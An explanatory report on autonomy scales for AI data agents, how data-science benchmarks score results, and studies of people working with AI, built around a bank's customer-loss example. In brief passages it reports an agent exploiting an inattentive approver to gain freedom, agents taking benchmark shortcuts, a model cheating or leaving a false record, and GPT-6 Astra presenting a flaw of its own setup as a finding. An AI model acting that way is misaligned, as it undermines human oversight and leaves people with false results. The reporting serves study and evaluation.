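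What happens to the bank's rule depends on which of the five roles the analyst takes. An **operator** writes the rule and decides whether to accept any suggestions from the agent. A **collaborator** receives a draft plan that contains the rule and can rewrite it, or can define the rule and leave the data cleaning to the agent. A **consultant** can comment on the agent's work but can't edit it, and the agent asks for advice as it goes, for example about what managers would regard as a lost customer.

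An **approver** can see the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it. The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something that requires permission. It stops at the rule only if someone listed definitions among the things that need approval. An **observer** can only read the agent's log and switch it off.

The analyst's influence probably drops most between the consultant and approver levels. In the example from Feng and colleagues, the agent at the consultant level might ask the user what the report should achieve, while the agent at the approver level picks a format and asks for a yes or no. A bank analyst who has to explain what losing a customer means may well think of people who keep their account open but have their salary paid elsewhere, but will probably click yes if the agent only asks, "Use account closure within six months?"

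Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of rubber-stamping and point out that an agent with aims contrary to the user's could exploit an inattentive approver to gain more freedom. In discussing company safety rules, they conclude that an agent that can earn money unaided and one that fails until a user gives a simple approval carry similar risks. By the same reasoning, an approver at the bank who always clicks yes provides no more oversight than an observer.

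The levels on the two scales don't match. At level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, a person still approves important actions, while at L4 on the data-agent scale, nobody supervises. A bank that reads "Level 4" in a vendor's brochure has to ask which scale the vendor means.

### Questions, refusals and defaults

An assistant can do more than answer a question as asked. If a manager types "How many customers did we lose last year?", the assistant could count closed accounts and give a number, or it could first ask whether to include accounts that are open but no longer used. The manager can answer that in ten seconds, and may not have known there was a choice to make. Testini and colleagues found that most tests of AI in data science look either at assistants that follow instructions or at agents that work alone. One of the few exceptions they name is CoSQL, a 2019 test in which assistants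 help users clarify what they want.

Suppose the manager then asks whether lower fees would have kept those customers. The bank's records can't settle that unless the bank has varied its fees, so a good assistant will decline to give a figure and explain why. This takes considerable judgement about what the data can show. Yet on Sheridan and Verplank's list, an assistant that declines and does no more would sit at level 1, the same as having no assistant. The scales measure how much of the work a machine takes on, not how well it recognises work that it shouldn't do.

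Offering options, at levels 2 to 4 on the same list, leaves the choice to the person but also directs their attention. An analyst choosing between "closed the account", "no payments for 90 days" and "balance under 50 euros" may never think to ask where the salary goes. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment on a control task in which conditions kept changing. People and machines that generated options jointly did worse than either did alone. Writing a definition with a week to spare is a very different job, so the result is only a reason to be careful. As a precaution, the analyst could write down a rule before looking at the machine's options.

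An assistant or agent can also act unless somebody stops it, as at level 6. OpenAI's data agent similarly falls back on a default date range. A default works well for dates, because the reader can see them in the answer and ask again, but it works badly for the rule about who has left, because every later figure depends on that rule.

When an agent consults a person matters for the same reason. Testini and colleagues describe a classification by Cihon and colleagues (2024) that separates agents that consult a person at every step from those that do so only at the end. An analyst who first sees the rule at the end has to reject the whole study to change the rule, and may decide the rule is good enough if the deadline is the next morning.

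### What data scientists said they wanted

All these scales describe what a designer can build, and the people who would work with the result may want something else. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, put the question to employees of a multinational IT company who had worked on data projects. Respondents considered ten stages, from gathering requirements to making the final decision, and for each stage they had worked on they chose one of five levels:

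- L0: a person does the task.
- L1: a person chooses the method and settings, and the system carries them out.
- L2: the system chooses, and a person approves or changes the choice before anything runs.
- L3: the system goes ahead and reports its progress, and a person can step in at any time.
- L4: the system decides and does everything.

Most respondents said their current work had no automation. When asked what they would prefer in future, on average across the stages, 42% chose L2, in which the system proposes something and then waits, 22% chose L3, and 14% chose full automation.

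Respondents wanted the most automation in building new columns from the data, fitting models and putting models into use, and the least in gathering requirements and making final decisions. People in every role thought that gathering requirements, the stage where the bank would decide who counts as having left, should stay fairly manual.

Preferences also differed by role. Data scientists mostly chose L2 or L3, while business domain experts and non-technical staff generally preferred L3 or L4, except when gathering requirements. Wang and colleagues suggest that domain experts don't want to control the details of model building because they neither understand them nor need to. That is reasonable if the model is sound, but the people most willing to hand over the work are also the least likely to notice when it isn't.

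Respondents wanted the most explanation for building new columns and putting models into use, two of the stages where they also wanted the most automation. In most stages they rated information about the system's confidence as extremely important.

The survey is weak evidence about preferences today. Respondents volunteered, all worked for one company, and only 75 of the 217 who qualified finished it. They answered in May 2020, when automation meant AutoML, and most had little experience using it in their own work. Wang and colleagues expected complete automation to be years, if not decades, away. OpenAI's self-service agent is already closer to what the non-technical respondents asked for than to what the data scientists wanted.

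A more basic difficulty is that people may not know what level they are working at. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own part was. Some misjudged when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response, which the study calls "prompt gambling". An analyst who prefers L2 may be using L3 without knowing it, if the system's pauses look like requests for approval but the work continues in the background.

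### What a single number leaves out

Each step up the data-agent scale changes the agent in a different way. At L2 it gains access to databases and tools, and at L3 it starts choosing the sequence of steps. At L4 it works without a supervisor and begins to set its own tasks, and at L5 it becomes inventive. Only the steps to L3 and L4 concern autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat tools as a matter of agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which they distinguish from autonomy. In their example, a program that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

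Inventiveness is also separate from autonomy. An agent can devise a new method and still wait for permission to use it. Linacre's agent came up with new rules for matching names while a person guided it.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose has a version of the same problem. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate T, a user offers the help typical of an approver, then that of a consultant, and so on until the agent reaches T. The least help that gets it there determines the agent's level. But the amount of help an agent needs reflects its capability, and the paper's main argument is that designers can set autonomy independently of capability. An agent that the bank has configured to ask before every merge might pass all the tasks alone and be rated level 5, although the bank runs it at level 2.

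The bank needs to know separately what a system can do, what its owner allows it to do and who is responsible for the result. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) distinguishes more of these by using the five user roles and also scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The dimensions include its autonomy, what actions it may take, how many systems it can reach, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can undo what it does. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't average out a serious danger.

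This avoids the averaging problem of the two bank agents above, but it puts both in the same tier. Working with regulated data scores 3, and a bank's customer records would normally qualify, so both agents would be high-risk. So would an assistant that only reads those records and does nothing without the analyst's approval. The overall tier is a reason for the bank to be careful with all three, but to decide where a person should step in, the bank would have to go back to the separate scores.

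### How far the comparison with driving goes

Zhu and colleagues modelled their scale on SAE J3016, a Society of Automotive Engineers standard that defines six levels of driving automation. People had been using "self-driving" for anything from driver assistance to cars that need no driver. The standard set out what the person and the machine are each responsible for at every level, which gave manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common vocabulary. The term "data agent" is also used loosely, and defining responsibilities by level suits data agents too. The distinction between L2 and L3 is especially useful because, on both scales, at L3 the machine takes over running the task and the person becomes its backup. A company that buys a data agent should know whether the agent has reached L3.

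The data levels would also benefit from the driving scale's limits on where and when automation can be used. A highly automated car drives itself only in certain areas and in specified weather, but the definitions of the data levels include no such limits. The bank could add them, for example by allowing L3 only for questions about closed accounts, using tables whose definitions the data team has agreed. Those definitions would help the system interpret the data, much as a map helps a driverless car navigate a city.

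The two scales differ more at the top. A data agent at L5 has to invent new methods, so one that did every existing kind of analysis perfectly and without supervision would still fall short, whereas a fully automated car only has to drive as well as a person does in every situation. Driving is also a single activity with much the same aim on every trip, while a data project may involve any of sixteen activities, and its aim can change halfway through.

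A driver who has to take over may have only seconds, which makes the middle levels dangerous on a motorway. An analyst can usually stop an agent and read its plan later, so supervised autonomy may be more workable in a bank than in a car. But the analyst may not know when to stop it, because a chart based on a bad rule about who has left can look normal, whereas everyone in a car notices when it drifts out of its lane. The bank would have to build its own warning, for instance by having the agent count departures under two different rules and stop for the analyst whenever the totals differ by more than 5%.

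## How do tests of AI data science decide what counts as success?

Benchmark scores for data agents can measure very different things. A score of 80% may mean that the agent's numbers matched an answer key, or that its predictions beat those of most human competitors. A 2025 survey by Testini and colleagues lists 34 tests, 15 for assistants and 19 for agents. Its three main findings concern the work the tests cover, how much freedom they give the AI, and what scorers compare the AI's answers with.

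### What the tests cover and leave out

Testini and colleagues sorted the tests by the sixteen activities that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had identified. Most tests cover only a few of them, mainly understanding a dataset, preparing it and fitting a model. Only four of the 34 tests require any business understanding, the phase in which the bank decides who counts as having left, and none of the four scores it directly. No test covers obtaining new data or turning findings into a product. Several tests cover database queries, but hardly any cover the rest of data management.

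These gaps have practical causes. Exploration has no fixed right answer to mark against, and a test of business understanding needs a client the AI can question. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can clean and model the bank's table, but almost no evidence that it would notice the customers who moved their salary elsewhere and left ten euros in their accounts.

Nearly all the tests also cover only one extreme of autonomy or the other: a model answers a fixed prompt, or an agent works alone until it submits something. Testini and colleagues found only four exceptions. Buyers will therefore find very few tests of the arrangement preferred by the data workers Wang and colleagues surveyed, in which the system proposes a step and waits.

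The third finding is that many tests are designed on the assumption that the AI will do the task as a person would. Some require it to follow the steps a human analyst would take. Others use reference-based scoring, which marks an answer by how closely it matches a human-made solution, even where several answers would be acceptable. Outcome-based scoring instead marks the final result against the goal, however the AI reached it. Testini and colleagues argue that this leaves room for task transformation.

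### From matching code to beating people

The strictest tests check the code itself. DS-1000 consists of 1,000 coding problems from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The problems were altered so that a model could not solve them just by repeating answers from its training data. The scorer runs the model's code on test cases with known outputs and also checks the code for particular functions, so a program that gets every output right in a different way can still fail.

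StatLLM tests models on 207 statistical tasks, which they must solve by writing code for SAS, a commercial statistics package. It scores the model's code by how similar it is to code that a person wrote. Similarity is a poor guide to correctness, because one wrong variable name can ruin an analysis while leaving nearly all of the code unchanged, and two correct programs may have few lines in common.

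*Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DSEval, a test meant to cover the whole course of a project. It consists of chains of problems, each of which starts from what the earlier ones left in the computer's memory. An agent might have to clean a table, for example, and then fit a model to it. A program marks the agent's work on every problem, which helps to locate mistakes, but the agent has to go through the stages that the designers chose.

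DA-Code puts more weight on the result. Most of its 500 tasks have a single reference table, chart or text file, produced by experienced annotators. The grader ignores anything the instructions left open and requires the rest to match exactly. For a chart, it may compare the underlying numbers. For tasks that call for a predictive model, the grader instead measures accuracy on hidden answers and gives partial credit.

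BLADE allows for disagreement among experts. It has 12 datasets and several expert solutions, and one of its research questions is whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The scorer compares each of the agent's choices, such as the variables, the transformations and the type of model, with the experts' choices and gives credit for a match with any of them.

DiscoveryBench scores only the agent's conclusion, not how the agent reached it. It has 264 tasks from published studies and 903 synthetic ones. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, checks whether the agent's claim has the same context, variables and relationship as the reference claim.

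MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It grades an agent's predictions with each contest's scoring formula and compares the result with a snapshot of the human leaderboard. An agent that would have ranked high enough earns a medal.

### One regression under seven scoring rules

A single question shows how much depends on these rules. It comes from DAEval, a set of 257 questions that belongs to a benchmark called InfiAgent-DABench. The question is whether countries' GDP per capita and life expectancy have a linear relationship, and the agent must fit a regression and report R-squared. R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the data accounts for:

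R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the file covers six countries, the figures are simple scores, Country F has published no GDP figure this year, and the question includes no instructions for handling missing figures. The data and the lack of instructions are invented for this example.

| Country | GDP score | Life expectancy score |
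|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | Missing (3 last year) | 2 |

The reference solution drops Country F, which gives a sum of squared errors of 1.9, a sum of squared distances of 10, and an R-squared of 0.81. The agent instead finds and uses last year's figure for Country F. Its sums are 5.23 and 13.33, so it reports an R-squared of 0.61.

Both treatments are defensible. Dropping the row avoids using an out-of-date figure. Filling it in keeps a country that may have stopped publishing data because of a war or an economic collapse, and leaving out such countries can make a relationship look tidier than it is. Both lines also have the same slope of 0.9 points of life expectancy for each extra point of GDP.

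The table shows how the agent's answer would fare if each benchmark's scoring rule were applied to this question.

| Scoring rule | What the scorer compares | Result for the agent that reports 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Outputs on test cases, and required functions | Passes if the test cases have no gaps and the code contains the required functions |
| StatLLM | The text of the code | Probably scores well, since only the handling of Country F need differ |
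| DSEval | The result of each step | Fails at cleaning, where the reference table has five rows, and perhaps at later steps too |
| DA-Code | The final number | Fails |
| BLADE | Each analytic choice, against several experts' choices | Gets full credit if an expert also filled the gap, and partial credit if none did |
| DiscoveryBench | The final claim | Passes, since richer countries still have higher life expectancy |
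| MLE-bench | Accuracy on hidden answers, against people's results | Depends on which countries are in the hidden data |

Applying the MLE-bench rule requires a different task, such as predicting life expectancy for countries the agent has not seen. The agent's line then predicts a third of a point less than the reference line for every country. The agent will probably lose if the hidden countries resemble A to E, and probably win if many resemble F. The score would show which treatment suits the hidden data, and the organisers may have left out countries with gaps for the same reason the reference solution did.

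DAEval uses exact matching, and an agent must get every part of a question right. Its reference answers came from Advanced Data Analysis, an OpenAI tool, so an agent that fails may only have given a different answer from the tool's, which is an odd basis for judging whether AI can do a person's job.

A careful analyst would report both 0.81 and 0.61 and explain that the difference comes from one country. This is the most useful answer, but an exact-match grader set to accept a single number can't credit it.

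Designers can avoid the problem by telling the agent how to treat missing rows, or by leaving out questions on which analysts might differ. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *DSGym*, a system for running several benchmarks in one environment. They rewrote DAEval's answer instructions where these clashed with the reference answers, for instance over rounding. They also built DSBio, a set of 90 tasks in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data. For each task, one expert wrote a solution and another tried to solve it using only the question and the data. If their answers differed, or the task was too easy or ambiguous, the experts revised or discarded it.

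This makes the marking fair, but it also removes a difficult part of an analyst's work. Two experts at the bank could easily disagree about who had left, so the question would have to be made more precise before it could be used in the test. In a real project, the analyst has to do that.

### Does marking the result encourage new methods?

Testini and colleagues infer from the scoring rules whether a test assumes that AI will substitute for people. That works well for DSEval, where the agent must follow the designers' steps, and for the required functions in DS-1000. It works less well for DA-Code, where the agent's answer must match the expected one exactly but the scoring does little to restrict how the agent reaches it. An agent that skips the charts an analyst would have drawn and reads the numbers directly can still submit the expected table.

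Outcome-based scoring has the opposite weakness, because it allows new methods but doesn't show whether an agent used any. An agent can win a medal on MLE-bench with the same techniques human competitors used, so someone would have to read its code to find out whether it did anything new.

Nie and colleagues examined failed attempts at prediction contests and mostly found shortcuts, although the scoring allowed original approaches. In one case, the agent submitted a guess based on the median and never modelled the images in the data. Agents often gave up on a complicated approach after a technical error and settled for the first thing that ran.

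A leaderboard also uses people as the standard, since a medal depends on how an agent's predictions compare with those of the people who entered a particular contest, often years ago. FeatEng, another test in the survey, does not compare models with people. In each of its 101 tasks, a model writes code to build useful new columns from a dataset. The scorer then trains a predictive model on the result and measures how much lower its error is than that of a model trained on the original data. An odd column that no analyst would have thought of scores the same as a conventional one if it reduces the error by the same amount.

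Even there, someone has already chosen what to predict. An agent in a contest to predict account closures cannot win by pointing out that the bank should look at salaries. Redefinition, the highest SAMR level, changes the task, but a benchmark's tasks must stay the same for scores to be comparable.

Unlike most tests, InsightBench requires agents to decide for themselves what to look for. It gives them vague goals, such as analysing the trends in a file of incidents, and 100 generated business datasets containing 475 planted findings. A language model then compares the agent's report with the planted findings, so an agent gets no credit for spotting a real pattern that nobody planted.

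The survey's third finding therefore holds for tests that require specific steps or code. The other tests score outcomes, which is necessary for measuring transformation but not sufficient, and a high score on them is not evidence that any transformation took place.

### Answers without the data

Another problem with marking only the conclusion is that a language model can sometimes guess it without opening the file. Most people could guess that richer countries have higher life expectancy, and so could a model, but the number 0.81 is much harder to guess.

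Nie and colleagues withheld the data files to test whether agents could answer without analysing them. If a question depends on its data, an agent without the file should do no better than guessing. Scores fell by 86.8% on DAEval, where agents must report exact results, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, where they must state the right relationship, and 40.5% on QRData, whose questions about statistics and causes include multiple-choice items. The three tests differ in other ways too, but the pattern is what one would expect if loose marking lets agents use general knowledge instead of analysis. Exact matching is unfair to the agent that kept Country F, but it makes it hard to score well without opening the file.

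The researchers suggest that the model may have seen the question or the dataset in training, that it may know the subject, or that the wording may give the answer away. Whichever explanation is right, an agent that presents what is usually true of banks as a finding would be useless for discovering that this bank's customers are unusual.

Nie and colleagues had five models attempt each question without the data and removed the questions that at least three answered correctly. On QRData, whose errors they had already corrected, this lowered models' scores by up to about 21%. The filter still keeps questions that two of the five models can answer from memory, and newer models may be able to answer more of the remaining questions that way.

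Some of the cleaned tests are also too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. On the corrected DAEval, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 92.3% and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 89.5%. On the hard questions in DABStep, which require several steps through financial data, scores ranged from 7.4% for GPT-4o to 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A bank that looked only at DAEval might have concluded that the choice of model hardly mattered.

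### Tests with a client to talk to

In the survey's four exceptions, the AI has someone to ask, so these come closest to testing how an agent would handle a manager's vague question.

CoSQL is built from about 3,000 recorded conversations in which people typed questions into a mock database program that an expert controlled. An AI system must write the database queries and recognise when a question is ambiguous or when the database cannot answer it. The scorer marks one reply at a time, so CoSQL can test whether a system recognises when it needs to ask a question, but not how it would handle a whole conversation of its own.

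The other three use a simulated user, a language model that plays the client or colleague. In BiasBenchmark, the agent must rate how biased a dataset is on a five-level scale, and the scorer compares the rating with the result of five standard measures of bias. Some requests are deliberately vague, and the simulated user answers the agent's questions from the original description of the task. A separate program uses the agent's logs to grade, among other things, how well it communicated with the user.

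Tapilot-Crossing has 1,024 exchanges from an imaginary company, with language models playing the staff and the client. In some tasks the agent must ask for missing details before it writes any code. But only the final code or answer is scored, so an agent that asks a good question gets the same mark as one that guesses correctly.

IDA-Bench comes closest to simulating a working relationship between a person and an agent. A language model extracts the main insights from a strong human solution to a Kaggle problem, and a simulated user gradually passes them to the agent as instructions and clarifications while the agent builds a predictive model. The agent's accuracy is then compared with that of the human solution. IDA-Bench also measures how accuracy changes with the number of exchanges, and Testini and colleagues say it is the only work in their survey that begins to examine the trade-off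 between autonomy and performance.

All three depend on a simulated user whose only information is a script. Suppose the simulated bank manager's script defines a lost customer as one who closes an account within six months. If the agent asks about customers who moved their salary elsewhere, the simulated manager can repeat the definition, make something up or fail to answer. A real manager might realise that these are the customers the bank most wants to keep, and change the question. An analyst's question is most valuable when it changes the client's mind in this way, which can't happen with a scripted user.

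Testini and colleagues similarly argue that the more unusual an agent's approach is, the less likely the simulated user can help with it. They suggest having people answer the unexpected questions and adding their replies to the script, which would help when another agent asks the same thing.

A simulated manager is also always available and can be asked any number of questions. An agent that asks 40 questions before it starts counting accounts could score well in a test but annoy the staff at the bank. Testini and colleagues recommend measuring human labour along with the quality of the result, and counting the agent's questions would be an easy way to start.

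### A scripted teammate who causes trouble

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, used a stricter script to test a broader set of skills. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. The tasks draw on sources such as aviation accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations, so the benchmark covers AI agents in general, not data science in particular.

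In each task, the tested model joins a small team in which one teammate causes a problem. That teammate follows a branching script of fixed lines. Language models label each of the tested model's messages, for instance as agreeing or challenging, and the label determines the teammate's next line. Every tested model therefore gets the same facts and the same kind of pressure. At the end, a program checks the outcome, such as the team's answer or the state of its files.

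A model might fail such a task because it lacks the technical skill. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues first have the model work alone with all the facts, and they count only the tasks it can solve that way. They then compare its results in a team where everyone behaves well with its results when a teammate causes trouble. All 19 models scored lower when a teammate caused trouble, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. The best model at its default settings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 76.6 out of 100 overall.

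Two of the eight aspects bear directly on data work. In one, a teammate, such as a branch manager who has noticed salaries disappearing, knows the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realise that it matters. The model has to keep asking until the teammate reveals it. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, while models that anyone can download passed 30%. That difference matters to a bank that wants to run a downloadable model on its own computers, perhaps for privacy.

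In the other set of tests, the model takes over from a weaker one that cheated or left a false record, and it has to check and repair that work. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these tests and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%. The two models were close on resisting unsafe pressure, so you could not have predicted the gap from their safety results.

General capability predicts much of a model's score as a teammate, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points. Like the simulated users, the scripted teammate can reveal a hidden fact but cannot learn anything from the conversation. The benchmark measures how well a model gets information that the benchmark's designers put there. Getting information is still a large part of talking to a client, and most data science tests leave it out.

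### How recent models score

Nie and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier on Lite, a smaller version of MLE-bench. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, each winning medals in 22.7% of contests. Most models made valid submissions in more than 80% of contests, so they could usually produce a working program but seldom one that competed with the best people. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its medal rate from 13.6% to 22.7%.

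The researchers used the same simple agent software for every model and turned off extra tools such as web search. The figures are therefore closer to a minimum for those models than to the best results anyone could get from them, and stronger models have come out since.

Nie and colleagues also assembled 54 harder and mostly newer contests. The best medal rate on these was 4.8%, and no model beat the median human entry in more than 14.3% of them. On DSBio, the bioinformatics tasks, the highest score was 43.3%. In a sample of failures from four models, 85% to 96% came from misunderstanding the biology or its specialised software. A similar failure at a bank would be an agent writing correct code without knowing what a dormant account is.

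Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead tested models on its own work. Marking by hand is expensive and hard to repeat, as Testini and colleagues note about an early study in which six professionals rated analyses by GPT-4. But a person can recognise a good answer that nobody expected, such as one that reports two values of R-squared.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including research design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

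Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, partly because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

One of the failures would be dangerous in any analysis. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The code worked and the numbers were real, but the finding was a result of the low limit.

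In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more models, including the two in the title. Again, none met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation, so the exact percentages mean little for a bank, but the pattern across types of work is more useful. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing experiments and interpreting results. Testini and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on much the same kind of work that the models did best. A buyer who relies on benchmark scores is therefore likely to overestimate how well agents would handle a whole project, because the scores mostly cover what agents do best.

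Epoch's method has a bias in the other direction. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its average score can stay low for years while people hand over more of their work to AI.

Epoch allowed each model one attempt without help, so it measured only whether a model could replace the person doing the task. A colleague who glanced at GPT-6 Astra's pilot might have asked why a fifth of the answers were blank, and the model could have raised the limit and run it again. Epoch counted that experiment against the model, which is right for a test of replacement, but for someone who plans to work with the model, how long a colleague would take to spot the problem matters more.

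## What happens when people work with AI, without it, or let it lead?

Epoch's tests couldn't measure what a human colleague would have added to a model's work. Measuring that requires some people to work without AI, others to work with it, and AI to work alone, all on the same tasks. Uplift is the difference AI makes compared with people working without it. Three recent studies of data work make some of these comparisons, and their results seem to conflict. In one, AI assistance had no measurable benefit. In another, it halved the time the work took. The third concludes that people and AI together do better than either alone.

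### Reproducing published results with the chatbots of 2024

The largest experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), studied computational reproducibility, which means running a published study's own code on its own data and getting the published numbers. At seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the researchers randomly sorted 288 participants, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams. Each team followed one of three sets of rules: human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance for everything.

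Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results from one social science paper, look for mistakes in the code or data, and propose and run two robustness checks. These extra analyses test whether a finding holds under a different reasonable analytical choice. At every event, two of the papers contained mistakes that the organisers knew about but had not made public.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
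|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT had little room to improve the reproduction rate, because the organisers had already reproduced every chosen result with small changes such as correcting file paths, and nearly all the human-only teams also succeeded. Finding errors was much harder. Teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average, so the performance of people working without AI is not a high standard for this task.

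A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as an incorrectly built outcome variable. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). This is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT made people worse at this task, though the human-only teams varied widely, and those using the statistics program Stata found far more major errors than anyone else. AI-assisted teams also missed a slightly larger share of the known errors, but chance could explain that difference.

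Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the human-only teams may have tried harder, while other teams left some of the responsibility to the AI. In focus groups the following April, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams had been no faster on average.

### What "AI-led" meant

In the AI-led teams, people carried messages to and from a chatbot rather than leaving an agent to work by itself. The rules barred them from reading the paper or looking at the code and data. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT, asked it what to do and followed its instructions. ChatGPT at the time ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o and could run only Python, while the studies used Stata or R. If it got stuck, the team could run code on its own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had supplied, apart from changes to file paths and software settings. The organisers trusted the teams to follow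 these rules.

A researcher who could have found a misnamed variable in two minutes was therefore not allowed to look for it. The 37% reflects both the limits of an early chatbot and a ban on human expertise, so it doesn't measure how often an autonomous agent would succeed, or how well an analyst would do by leaving most of the work to AI and stepping in when something looked wrong. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "proto-agentic" and regard the result as a lower bound. The result does show what can happen when people pass along work they can't check.

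Even so, they see a possible use for a 37% success rate. Reproducing one economics paper costs about $365 on average, so many papers are never checked, and an automated first pass could cover some of them. A paper that passed might still contain errors, because rerunning faulty code can reproduce the same wrong result.

### Agents that can run the code themselves

Agents have since become much better at this. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether an agent can produce particular results from the code and data behind a published paper. At the hardest level, the agent gets no instructions for running the code beyond the README file, the introductory notes that come with it. In 2024 the best agent scored 19% at that level (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*).

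In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent now solves all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and several others miss only one. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer separate the leading agents. By reading the agents' logs, the researchers also found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these faults.

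The software around a model matters nearly as much as the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but 51.3% in another program, CORE-Agent. When the original code wouldn't run, agents succeeded 95% of the time if they repaired it but only 68% if they rewrote it from scratch. This may help explain why the AI-led teams struggled in 2024, when ChatGPT had to rewrite a Stata study in Python before it could run the study itself.

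Across repeated runs of five agents, 93% of attempts succeeded, but the agents' stated confidence averaged only 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer could not use it to decide which results to check first.

### Twice as fast, mostly without the person

Nadgir and colleagues then ran a small randomised experiment to test whether such an agent helps people. Five evaluators each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using Codex running GPT-5.4 for five papers and working by hand for the other five. That made 50 sessions across 20 machine learning and social science papers. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI. Each session could last up to three hours. The researchers told the agent to ask for help if two or three attempts to get past an obstacle failed.

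Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions assisted by the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did.

In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started it, so an experiment about collaboration mostly measured substitution. People contributed in the other six sessions. For example, one agent made major errors and needed redirecting, and another spent a long time on a wrong approach before asking its evaluator to approve a different one. The experiment had no group of agents working entirely alone, so it can't show how many of those six sessions would have failed without a person.

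The time saved is also hard to interpret because nobody checked whether the reproductions were correct. The researchers could compare them only with the numbers in the papers, and they had deliberately included two papers that earlier investigators could not reproduce perfectly. An evaluator who quickly accepted a wrong result would have counted as fast. Nadgir and colleagues add that reproducing code by hand gives people an understanding of the code and data, which their measure leaves out. An analyst may need that understanding to notice a major error.

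All five evaluators co-wrote the paper. They knew what the study was about and which condition they were in, and may have worked differently without meaning to. OpenAI, which makes Codex, gave the project computing credit. The researchers published detailed session logs, so others can look for signs of bias, but the logs can't remove it. A twofold difference is large enough that some speed-up is probably real, at least for people like these and for papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes. Five people are too few to say how much a typical analyst would gain.

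### How often agents reproduce a whole paper

Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents working without human help on 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex got 62.1%. They counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent got every task from it right. Claude Code reproduced 78.0% of the papers, and Codex reproduced 35.8%.

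The researchers kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, so these rates don't show how much of social science is reproducible. A journal that ran the same agents on every paper it received would see more failures, some of them caused by problems in the papers.

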